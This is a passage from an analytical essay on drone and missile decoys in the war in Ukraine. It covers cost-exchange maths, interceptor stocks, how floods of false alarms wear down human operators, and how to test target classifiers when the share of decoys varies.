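chance of drawing fire × shots fired × price per shot > price of the decoy

Frontliner prices a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. Komersant's *Air defense effectiveness is declining* reports that a Patriot missile can cost $4 million, though it puts a Shahed at only $20,000 and up. The next table uses $2,500 for a decoy and assumes $500,000 for a cheaper missile and $2,500 for an interceptor drone, a small drone that rams its target or explodes beside it.

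| What the shooter fires | Price per shot | Shots at each decoy | Chance of drawing fire at which the decoy breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Cheaper missile | $500,000 | 1 | 1 in 200 |
| Interceptor drone | $2,500 | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Interceptor drone | $2,500 | 1 | Certain |

Almost any decoy that reaches the radar costs the attacker much less than the defender spends on missiles to shoot it down, but if the defender uses interceptor drones that rarely miss, the two sides spend about the same.

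Most air defences use several weapons, and the expensive ones account for most of the cost, so the defender saves most by firing fewer of them at decoys. Suppose 5 percent of decoys draw a $500,000 missile, 60 percent draw one $2,500 interceptor drone, and the rest are jammed or ignored. The average decoy then costs the defender $25,000 in missiles and $1,500 in interceptor drones. Halving the price of interceptor drones would save $750 per decoy, while halving the share of decoys that draw a missile would save about $12,500.

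The condition leaves out the crews and vehicles that launch the decoys, and everything a decoy achieves besides wasting ammunition. A decoy that costs more than the ammunition it wastes can still be worth launching if its camera finds a radar, or if the air-defence battery has no ammunition left when the next Shahed arrives.

### A battery with 40 interceptors

Suppose Russia sends 30 Shaheds and a number of decoys against a battery that has 40 interceptors and no time to reload. Each interceptor always stops one drone. The battery cannot tell the Shaheds from the decoys, so it picks targets at random until it runs out of interceptors.

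| Decoys | Interceptors fired | Shaheds stopped | Shaheds that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 24 | 6 |
| 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 90 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

Once there are more drones than interceptors, the average number of Shaheds that get through is

Shaheds × (1 − interceptors / all drones)

The first ten decoys only use up the spare interceptors, but the next ten let six Shaheds through. Twenty decoys would cost $50,000, about the price of one Shahed. To get six through without decoys, Russia would have to send 46 Shaheds, and the extra 16 would cost $800,000, or $320,000 at Komersant's lower price. Six Shaheds would get through however little the interceptors cost, because the battery has only 40.

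A modest ability to recognise decoys would help a great deal. If the battery could reject half of the 20 decoys without rejecting any Shaheds, it would have 40 interceptors for 40 drones and stop every Shahed. Rejecting the other half would leave it with ten spare interceptors, which would matter if more drones or missiles were on the way. A battery that had to keep ten interceptors in reserve could fire only 30, and it would let 12 of the 30 Shaheds through if it could not tell them from the 20 decoys.

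### Stocks and factories

Over a longer period, the shooter can fire only as many interceptors as it receives. The 50,000 decoys in Russia's plan for 2026 would raise the number of successful interceptions needed to stop every drone that year from 60,000 to 110,000. The decoys would cost Russia $100 to $150 million, between 2 and 5 percent of what it would spend on both kinds of drone at Frontliner's prices. Another 50,000 interceptor drones would cost Ukraine about the same, $125 million at $2,500 each, but Ukraine would also need the factories to build them and trained crews to use them.

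Interceptor missiles can run out even when somebody is willing to pay for more. Frontliner reports that Lockheed Martin can produce up to 52 PAC-3 missiles a month for the Patriot system, while Russia fires more than 100 ballistic missiles a month at Ukraine. The company plans to raise production to 166 a month, but not until 2030. Ukraine intercepted 17 percent of ballistic missiles in April 2026, down from an average of 37 percent in the first quarter. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which co-publishes Welsch's monitor, says the likely cause was a shortage of interceptors, including PAC-3s, after heavy use in the conflict with Iran.

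That shortage makes each missile fired at a decoy harder to replace, though decoy drones did not cause it. The evidence from fighter aircraft is more direct. RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, by Justin Bronk, reports that Ukraine's F-16s have shot down well over 1,000 one-way attack drones since 2024. This has sped up wear on the aircraft and left the air force seriously short of air-to-air missiles. Bronk does not say how many decoys the pilots also shot down.

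### Cheaper ways to stop drones

The most direct response to cheap decoys is to shoot them down with cheap interceptors. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine tested interceptor drones in combat in 2025 and began using them at scale in 2026. Sorties rose by nearly 55 percent from February to March, and by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones.

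Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June 2026, 1,500 in July and more than 4,000 in October. Frontliner wrote in July that interceptor drones could not shoot them down, although Anokhin had already mentioned reports of Ukrainian Sting interceptors doing so. Ukraine also uses aircraft and missiles against them, at much higher cost. According to *До 85% збитих цілей, але є проблема*, Ihnat said in October that interception rates had reached 85 percent on some days but that Ukraine needed more missiles and ammunition. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that satellite internet disruptions threatened this progress.

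The commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters that by 6 December Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones. He called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). By the cost condition above, a decoy that could pass for one of these drones would be worth far more to Russia than a Gerbera, as long as shooting down the jets requires more expensive weapons.

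Gun ammunition is cheap, but a gun crew can only reach drones that fly low and close enough. Welsch says the jet-powered Geran-3 can fly as high as 9,000 metres and recommends supplying guns that can reach the new drones' altitude. An attacker can also route its drones around known gun positions, which cameras on decoys can help it find.

Jamming costs almost nothing per drone and doesn't require telling decoys from Shaheds, but Russia has made its armed drones harder to jam. Anokhin describes new 16-element antennas that help them keep their satellite navigation, and Frontliner describes radio links that pass signals from drone to drone. According to Welsch, a Geran-4 can keep following its target even if it loses contact with its operator in the final approach. If Russia fits this equipment only to armed drones, jamming could also serve as a crude test, because the drones that kept their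 course would be more likely to be armed. Russia could defeat the test by spending more to fit its decoys with the same equipment.

An air defence can also hold its fire unless a drone threatens something valuable. Israel's Iron Dome does this with rockets, by calculating where each will land and ignoring those heading for open ground. This saves interceptors without having to tell real weapons from decoys. It works well for unguided rockets, whose paths are predictable once the motor stops, but a drone can turn at any time, and the Parodiyas circling over the Kyiv region were not obviously heading anywhere. Waiting until a drone's destination is clear leaves fewer chances to shoot and may mean shooting it down over a city.

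Bronk proposes a NATO squadron of armed jet trainers as an option between fighters and interceptor drones. Trainers cost much less to fly than frontline fighters and have room for a second crew member, who can search with a thermal camera while the pilot watches through night-vision goggles. The crew might also be able to take a closer look before firing. But by the time they are close enough to recognise a decoy, they have already spent most of the flight on it, so holding fire would save only a rocket.

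### Decoys beyond Ukraine

NATO countries already face this problem on a smaller scale. In September 2025, Dutch F-35s shot down several drones over Poland, probably with AIM-120 radar-guided missiles. Bronk describes the drones as "Geran or Gerbera" types. In 2026, Romanian F-16s shot down at least three drones in July, a Spanish F/A-18 shot down one in August, and Italian Eurofighters shot down an unidentified one over Lithuania in September. Bronk argues that regular patrols of this kind are an unsustainable use of expensive aircraft, flying hours and missiles.

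A few drones will not empty NATO's stocks, but each drone, armed or not, can force a fighter into the air. Ignoring presumed decoys would also be unsafe, because some may be armed. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, a Gerbera-2 with a warhead turned up on Poland's Baltic coast in mid-September.

ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) describes hundreds of Ukrainian drones keeping Russia's air defences busy for hours in one night. Russia's defence ministry claims to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, according to Owl Insight. The ministry doesn't report how many drones Ukraine launched or how many were decoys, so nobody can calculate an interception rate or a decoy ratio from its total.

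The United States uses decoys against Iran partly to gather information. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, wrote in September that wreckage was the clearest evidence yet of American forces using the ADM-160 in Iran. The ADM-160 is a small air-launched decoy that imitates a larger aircraft on radar. In October Iran said it had recovered an American target drone intact. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, suggested that such a drone could provoke Iran's air defences into reacting so that the United States could gather intelligence on them.

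A decoy can be useful without drawing a missile. If an Iranian crew turns on its radar to examine the decoy, American sensors can record the signal and locate the radar, even if the crew correctly decides not to fire.

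## How floods of alarms wear down operators

A decoy that draws no missile can still take up an operator's time, because the operator may have to examine it before deciding not to fire. When there are many decoys or false alarms, operators may have too little time for each one. They also change how much evidence they require as real targets become rarer, and after enough false alarms they may stop taking the system's warnings seriously. These problems need different remedies. For example, extra staff would shorten a queue of alarms but would not restore trust in a system that is usually wrong.

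### How long an alarm waits

Suppose one analyst handles alarms in the order they arrive and takes three minutes over each on average, which makes 20 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, alarms arrive at random and handling times vary widely around their average. The average time from an alarm's arrival to the analyst's decision is then

time in hours = 1 / (alarms the analyst can clear per hour − alarms arriving per hour)

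The table also shows how many alarms the analyst decides within 15 minutes, which matters if a launcher drives away after that.

| Alarms per hour | Average time to a decision | Decided within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 92% |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 71% |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 39% |
| 19 | 60 minutes | 22% |
| 20 or more | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

At 19 alarms an hour, the analyst has an average of only three spare minutes an hour, so when alarms arrive in a cluster, they take hours to clear. If the analyst recognises 90 percent of launchers at both alarm rates, adding nine false alarms an hour to the original ten lowers the share recognised in time from 83 to 20 percent.

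A flood also causes delays after it ends. If 40 alarms an hour arrive for two hours and the analyst clears about 20 an hour, a backlog of about 40 builds up. An alarm that joins the end of the queue waits about two hours. Even if arrivals drop to ten an hour, the backlog takes another four hours to clear.

At 19 alarms an hour, a second analyst sharing the queue would cut the average time to clear an alarm from 60 minutes to about four. The deceiver would then have to trigger roughly 20 more alarms an hour to overload both analysts. They could also start with the highest-scoring alarms instead of the oldest. This would work well against clutter but less well against good decoys, which also score high.

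Computer security teams already receive more alarms than they can handle. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, measures the problem partly by the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites figures from the security company Vectra AI that teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67 percent of them, and consider 83 percent false. If each analyst handled 20 alerts an hour, a team would need ten analysts on duty around the clock to keep up. Vectra sells products that address this problem, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

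### Hiding an attack among feints

In a denial-of-service attack, someone sends a computer so many requests that it cannot answer the genuine ones. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes a version aimed at people, in which the attacker hides real attacks among *feints*, fake attacks that trigger alerts. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), a fuller version of the same work, gives the example of an attacker who keeps entering wrong passwords for a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The login alerts distract the operators from the temperature alerts.

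In the first paper's model, every new alert ends any inspection in progress, so the operator reaches a decision only if there is enough time between alerts. The proposed remedy is to highlight one alert in every few and make the others inconspicuous, for example by muting them or showing them in a light colour. The operator then has until the next highlighted alert to finish the inspection.

Suppose alerts arrive once a minute on average and each inspection takes two minutes. The model's formula gives the following results.

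| Alerts highlighted | Inspections the operator finishes | Finished inspections per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 14 |
| 1 in 2 | 41% | 20 |
| 1 in 3 | 68% | 23 |
| 1 in 4 | 86% | 21 |
| 1 in 5 | 95% | 19 |

Hiding two out of three alerts leaves most of them unread but lets the operator finish more inspections. Hiding more than that frees up time the operator does not need for inspections.

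In Huang and Zhu's own numerical example, hiding some alerts lowered the overall risk when the penalty for an undecided alert was about as large as the reward for a correct decision. When the penalty was far larger, highlighting every alert was best. The second result depends partly on how they add up penalties. They sum them over a series of inspections and give later inspections less weight, so the total for a policy of longer inspections includes penalties for more unread alerts. Measured per 100 alerts, as in the table, highlighting one in three is best whatever the penalty for an undecided alert.

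The benefit also depends on operators dropping what they are doing whenever a new alert appears. An operator who finished each inspection and then took the next alert to arrive would complete about 33 inspections per 100 alerts with no alerts hidden. Training operators to ignore interruptions might therefore work better than hiding alerts, if they could learn to do it.

The model in *RADAMS* adds the operator's experience, stress and tendency to switch between alerts. Software learns by trial and error how many alerts to play down, up to three in a row. In the best case this cut the simulated risk by 20 percent, from $1,527 to $1,221. Both papers rely on simulations with assumed arrival rates, inspection times and costs, and neither tested the method on people. An attacker who knew about the software might send a feint and launch the real attack just afterwards, while the software was playing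 down new alerts.

### Missing targets because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of real targets when targets become rare, even if they have plenty of time. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 percent. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

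Wolfe later proposed two causes: people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, and they require more evidence before calling something a target. Requiring more evidence means raising the threshold, which psychologists call the observer's *criterion*. Some increase is sensible, since the optimal threshold rises as targets become rarer. But raising it can be a serious mistake if a missed target does far more harm than a false alarm.

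In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared in 40 to 60 percent of trials with one where they appeared in 1 to 30 percent, most often 2 to 5 percent.

| What they measured | Estimate, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the criterion when targets were rare | 1.80 | 1.46 to 2.14 |
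| Fall in sensitivity when targets were rare | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Extra rise in the criterion with feedback after each trial | 0.97 | 0.08 to 1.86 |

These standard deviations mostly measure how much observers differ from one another, so they differ from the units used in the earlier bell curves. The observers' criterion rose a lot, but their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other objects, did not clearly change. On a ROC graph, they moved along roughly the same curve towards fewer false alarms and more misses.

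Feedback probably strengthens the effect because people repeatedly see how rare targets are. When 98 trials in 100 contain no target, they learn after nearly every trial that "no target" was the right answer. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right.

The average of 1.80 may be too high for other reasons. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished. The analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because they did not report enough data.

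Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later examined the same 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in that session, where half the cases had cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that airport screeners are also susceptible and that the effect is hard to reduce.

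Mind wandering may be another reason people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds had been on the task. The T appeared in 10 percent of trials for one group and 50 percent for the other. People missed more targets when their minds wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for much of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues think the rarity of targets also has some direct effect.

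If wandering attention causes most of the misses, shorter shifts may help more than telling operators to be less cautious. It is less clear how far this applies to decoys, because an operator facing a stream of objects that closely resemble missile launchers may find it easier to stay alert than someone doing the dull task of looking for a T that is hardly ever there.

### When rarity makes people less cautious

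Rare targets can also have the opposite effect. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals check identity documents, describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted dots ranging from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, they began calling some purple dots blue. They received no feedback, and seem to have widened their idea of "blue" because they were using the word so rarely.

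This widening is less common when people search for objects. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues, both groups became more cautious when they received feedback and cancerous cells were rare. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly.

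Past experience can also make people too quick to act. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026) reports an experiment at Cardiff University in which 48 students played firefighters in smoke-filled virtual buildings, each containing 25 gas cylinders. The students had to remove the explosive cylinders, which were wider than some of the harmless ones and narrower than others, and then rescue a trapped person.

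Half the students trained in buildings with an average of two explosive cylinders, and the other half in buildings with six. The experimenters then tested half of each group with two and half with six. Before the test, they told the students truthfully whether the number would rise, fall or stay about the same.

When tested with two explosive cylinders, students who had trained with six removed more harmless cylinders than students who had trained with two, even though the experimenters had told them to expect far fewer explosives. In the tests with six, the training made no difference. Students in every group missed few explosive cylinders, and the results were similar with or without an alarm and the threat of an explosion.

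Each group had only 12 students, and each student was tested on only six buildings. Removing a harmless cylinder wasted only a little time, while missing an explosive one could be disastrous, so it was safer to remove too many. The students also got no feedback after each test building, which Tai and colleagues think may have slowed their adjustment. The experiment still suggests that a warning about enemy decoys may not be enough to change how operators judge what they see.

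### A sudden flood and a long one

None of these experiments involved weapons or a deceiver, so applying them to decoys is an inference. They suggest that a sudden flood of decoys may at first cause wasted shots, because operators keep the threshold they learned when most objects were real. If the flood continues and operators find out that most of the objects were fakes, they may become more cautious and start missing real targets.

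In the earlier example with 100 tanks and 1,900 fakes, a shooter that kept its old threshold wasted 301 missiles, while one that moved to the best new threshold missed 68 tanks. Human operators might start out wasting about as many missiles as the first shooter, then become more reluctant to fire and miss more tanks.

*How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of people judging skin lesions, gives some idea of how long this might take. It cites earlier experiments in which people seemed to base their criterion on the last two or three dozen trials, or between one and two hours' worth at 20 alarms an hour. But in the skin-lesion study, the effect of one set of trials often lasted through all 80 trials of the next set, which would be four hours at the same rate.

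For hours after a flood, operators could also remain too reluctant to believe alarms. A deceiver might send its real weapons just after the decoys stop, when the operators are most likely to dismiss them. It could then wait for this reluctance to fade and repeat the cycle.

A crew that learns what it shot at may raise its threshold for firing within a day. Otherwise, it may keep wasting missiles for as long as the flood of alarms lasts.

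False feedback can also change how people decide. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training look for cancers in mammograms, 4 percent of which contained one. They told one group, regardless of its actual results, that its members were missing about 40 percent of cancers while most people missed 20 percent. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change significantly. Operators who have just lost a radar to a drone they ignored might react the same way and start firing at every decoy.

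In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues gave people false feedback about both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both. People missed as many cancers as before and raised more false alarms. Stressing the medical importance of the task helped people find cancers, but having them sign a pledge to do their best did not.

Double screening, in which two people examine each image, has reduced misses in several studies. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared it with *catch trials*, images with known targets that supervisors insert to make targets seem more common, and found that catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening. But double screening takes twice as much of the analysts' time, so two analysts who could clear 40 alarms an hour by dividing them can clear only 20, and a smaller flood would overwhelm them.

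### The cry-wolf effect

People who hear many false alarms may respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes a fatal case off the Scottish coast in April 2016. A fishing boat's flood alarm had woken the crew so often for no reason that they switched it off. The boat flooded and three of them drowned.

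Hospitals have a similar problem. Studies cited in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* found that 85 to 99.4 percent of clinical alarms were invalid, and that intensive-care nurses had up to 350 alarms per bed per day, about one every four minutes. The false alarms measurably slowed responses to real emergencies.

Ignoring alarms can be reasonable. If only 2 percent of them are real and each takes an hour to check, an operator's time may be better spent on other work. The danger is that operators will also ignore a more reliable alarm, or keep ignoring the old one after the false alarms have subsided. Trusting a system too much is also harmful, as reliance on Patriot's automation in 2003 showed.

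In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested whether people trust alarms as much as they should. They asked 80 students to pick out faulty products by judging the lengths of bars on a screen. Half the products were faulty. A red cue advised the students to reject a product, and a green cue advised them to accept it. For half of the students, 90 percent of the red cues were correct, and for the other half, 70 percent were. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that the students' own judgement would be better than the 70 percent system but worse than the 90 percent one.

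The students should therefore have followed the better system and ignored the worse one. Instead, they relied too little on the better system, though less so when they got feedback after each decision. They also followed the worse system to some extent, even with feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people may treat an alarm system as a teammate and share the work with it, without carefully considering which of them is better at the task.

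This experiment is only indirect evidence about decoys, because its two systems differed in how well they told good products from faulty ones. An enemy who adds more decoys of the same kind lowers a classifier's precision without changing how well it tells decoys from real targets. The better system had the same rates as the classifier in the first tank example, 90 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms. With 19 decoys for every tank, those rates would give a precision of only 32 percent, far lower than that of either system in the experiment.

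A closer test would use the same classifier throughout and change only the share of alarms that are real. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes open-source software that researchers could adapt for this. Participants play security analysts who decide which alerts about suspicious logins to escalate, and the software checks their decisions against the correct answers.

Experiments with drivers have had mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watched road scenes with warning sounds of high or low reliability and ignored the warnings in both cases. In some earlier simulator studies cited in that paper, drivers followed warnings less when false alarms were more common, but others showed little difference. In one, unreliable warnings had an advantage, because drivers who had learned to ignore them coped better when the system missed a hazard. A flood of decoys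 might likewise make operators check more for themselves, if they still had time.

### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh trail

North Vietnam sent supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh trail in Laos, and the American sensor network there would have been an obvious target for deliberate false alarms. The network began operating in late 1967, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. Aircraft dropped sensors along the trail, and other aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a surveillance centre. Correll's *Igloo White* puts the number of sensors at 20,000.

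The evidence that the North Vietnamese set off the listening devices on purpose is weak. *Tales from the Ho Chi Minh Trail Igloo White* repeats stories that soldiers knew about the devices and played games with them, such as moving them, but presents the stories only as claims. Maurin's fake radio call at Pokrovsk is a better-documented example, although he is the only source for it. If the stories from Laos are true, a few soldiers could have made the Americans spend analysts' time, and perhaps bombs, on trucks that were not there.

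## Testing a system when the share of real targets is not fixed

Suppose an army is choosing between two classifiers, and each manufacturer has tested its own.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Fakes per target in the test | Precision in the test | Precision with 20 fakes per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 5% | 1 | 95% | 47% |
| Classifier B | 90% | 1% | 20 | 82% | 82% |

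A precision figure depends as much on the objects the tester chose as on the classifier. Classifier A had higher precision than classifier B in the tests, but A's manufacturer used only one fake per real target, while B's used 20. With 20 fakes per real target, A's precision would be 47 percent, because it accepts fakes five times as often as B does.

### Why a sample of past encounters is not enough

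The usual way to fix an unrepresentative test is to use a random sample of real cases. Suppose the army takes 10,000 objects at random from last month's drone footage, finds out what each one was, and counts two fakes for every real target. Classifier A's precision on this sample is 90 percent, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

That margin covers only the chance that the sample differs from the rest of last month's footage. If the enemy sets out 18 fakes per target next month, A's precision will be 50 percent. A sample ten times as large would have narrowed the margin but would not have helped anyone predict the fall.

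In Ukraine, decoys made up 54 percent of the drones in one large raid in December 2025 and 37 percent in another less than three weeks later. The enemy may also learn which decoys the classifier accepts as real targets and build more of them. The old test sample would then understate how often the classifier accepts decoys.

Past encounters are still useful for finding out which types of decoy the enemy has and how often the classifier accepts each type, but only if somebody reliably identifies the objects, including those the classifier rejected.

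### What testers can report instead

Testers can report the detection rate and a separate false-alarm rate for each type of fake, none of which depends on the mix in the test. Anyone can then calculate precision for another mix by extending the earlier formula to several types:

precision = detection rate / (detection rate + false alarms per real target)

Multiplying the number of fakes of each type per real target by that type's false-alarm rate, then adding up the results, gives the number of false alarms per real target.

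Suppose a classifier finds 90 percent of tanks but mistakes 1 percent of clutter, 5 percent of plywood decoys and 30 percent of inflatable decoys for tanks.

| Mix | Clutter per tank | Plywood decoys per tank | Inflatables per tank | False alarms per tank | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 71% |
| No decoys | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Plywood only | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 56% |
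| Inflatables only | 20 | 0 | 10 | 3.20 | 22% |

The last two mixes both have ten decoys per tank, but precision is 56 percent with plywood decoys and 22 percent with inflatables. A graph of precision against the decoy ratio therefore needs a separate curve for each type of decoy. Without clutter, the plywood curve would fall from 95 percent at one decoy per tank to 64 percent at ten and 15 percent at 100. The inflatable curve would fall from 75 percent to 23 and 3 percent at the same ratios.

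The calculation assumes that the classifier accepts each type as often in the field as it did in the test. This is more plausible if the types are narrow. "Inflatable tank" might cover heated and unheated models, seen from 500 or 5,000 metres, by day or at night, and the classifier may reject some of these much more often than others. The threshold must also stay the same as in the test, so a shooter that plans to raise it when decoys multiply needs acceptance rates measured at several thresholds.

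The assumption is less safe when people make the final decision. As the experiments on rare targets showed, people often become more cautious when most of what they see is fake, and a long queue of alarms may delay them until a launcher has left. A detection rate measured with one decoy per target may therefore not hold with 100 decoys per target. Testers can use any mix of targets and decoys to measure software that judges each image separately, but they need to test a crew at several decoy ratios.

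### How many trials a requirement takes

Suppose the army wants a precision of 90 percent from a classifier with a detection rate of 90 percent, when there are 100 decoys per real target. The classifier averages 0.9 hits per real target, so it can produce at most 0.1 false alarms per real target. Across 100 decoys, its false-alarm rate can be no higher than 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The tester then has to show that the false-alarm rate is that low. If it were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no false alarm in *n* independent trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5 percent at 2,995 trials. With a higher rate, the chance would be even smaller. If the classifier rejects about 3,000 decoys without a mistake, the tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000.

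Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded, and the 20 comes from the 1-in-20 chance of being wrong that a 95 percent limit allows.

| Decoys per real target | Highest false-alarm rate allowed | Trials needed with no false alarm | Trials needed if one is allowed |
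|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 10 | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Ten times as many decoys per target require about ten times as many trials.

A classifier that only just meets the requirement will nearly always fail the test. Even one with half the permitted false-alarm rate, 1 in 2,000, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a false alarm. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. If the test instead allows one false alarm in 4,740 trials, a classifier with that rate has a 92 percent chance of passing. The tester has to choose between these rules beforehand, because extending the test only after a failure gives a bad classifier a second chance to pass.

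The detection rate is uncertain too, but that uncertainty matters less. If the classifier finds 90 of 100 real tanks, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its true detection rate is at least about 84 percent. A detection rate of 84 percent would lower the highest allowable false-alarm rate only from 0.1 to 0.093 percent.

### Thirty decoys photographed a hundred times

Photographing 30 decoys 100 times each is a cheap way to get 3,000 trials, but the trials are not independent if a decoy's features fool the classifier either every time or never.

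Suppose 5 percent of the enemy's inflatables have a shape that always fools the classifier, and the rest never fool it. The false-alarm rate is then 5 percent, 50 times the limit. A sample of 30 inflatables has a 21 percent chance of containing none of the convincing ones, in which case the classifier would reject all 3,000 photographs. By the rule of three, 30 trials without a false alarm show only that the rate is below about 10 percent.

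Most cases lie between these extremes, because the light, angle and background also affect the verdict. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that such a sample is worth with the formula

effective trials = total looks / (1 + (looks per decoy − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how similar the verdicts on the same decoy are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. At a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 photographs give about as much information as 275 independent trials.

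Building 3,000 separate decoys would take 17 to 25 years at the rate of 10 to 15 a month that the Ukrainian steelmaker Metinvest could manage in 2023. Testers can get more test images from each decoy by moving it, repainting it and having different crews set it up. They can also simulate thousands of decoys, but if the simulation leaves out the sagging fabric of a real inflatable, every simulated image will have the same flaw.

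Trials, however many, provide no evidence about a type of decoy that nobody tested. Suppose the classifier just meets the requirement, with 100 decoys per tank and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The enemy then replaces one of every 100 decoys with a new type that the classifier mistakes for a tank half the time. False alarms per tank rise from 0.1 to about 0.6, and precision falls from 90 to 60 percent.

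### A claim with stated limits

A tester can still make a useful claim if it is limited to what the test covered. For example:

*With 95 percent confidence, at least 90 percent of flagged objects will be real on average, with up to 100 fakes per real target, for the listed types of fake and viewing conditions.*

Precision falls steadily as fakes are added, so a claim that holds at 100 per target also holds at any lower ratio. The highest ratio that the test supports for one type is

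maximum ratio = detection rate × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × upper limit on the false-alarm rate)

where *p* is the required precision. Suppose the classifier rejects 3,000 inflatables and 600 plywood decoys without a mistake. The upper limits are 0.1 and 0.5 percent, so the maximum ratios are 100 inflatables or 20 plywood decoys per target. The plywood limit is lower only because there were fewer trials, and not because plywood is more convincing.

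A claim that covers any mixture of the two must either use the lower ratio of 20 or state how much of the allowance of 0.1 false alarms each type uses. Fifty inflatables would use half the allowance, as would ten plywood decoys. Clutter also uses some of it, and 20 tractors with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would use a fifth.

Each additional type also adds a chance of a wrong upper limit. With two types at 95 percent confidence each, the tester can be only 90 percent sure that both limits are right. Raising the confidence to 97.5 percent for each restores 95 percent overall, but showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 then takes about 3,700 error-free trials per type.

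A commander who relies on such a claim also needs to know when conditions fall outside it. When new decoys appear, the classifier's verdicts can give the wrong ratio, as described earlier, so someone has to inspect a sample of the objects. If the sample has a higher share of fakes than the claim covers, or a type of fake it doesn't list, the commander could require a second sensor to confirm each target.

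### If the enemy exceeds the limit

The enemy can put out more than 100 decoys per target, especially if it learns the limit, so the army can base the limit on how many decoys the enemy can afford instead of choosing a round number.

Suppose analysts estimate that the enemy can spend at most $100,000 on decoys for each tank. The table shows the test needed for each decoy price if the enemy spends the full amount on decoys at that price and the army still wants 90 percent precision.

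| Price of a decoy | Most decoys per tank | Highest false-alarm rate allowed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | 1% | About 300 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| $100 | 1,000 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

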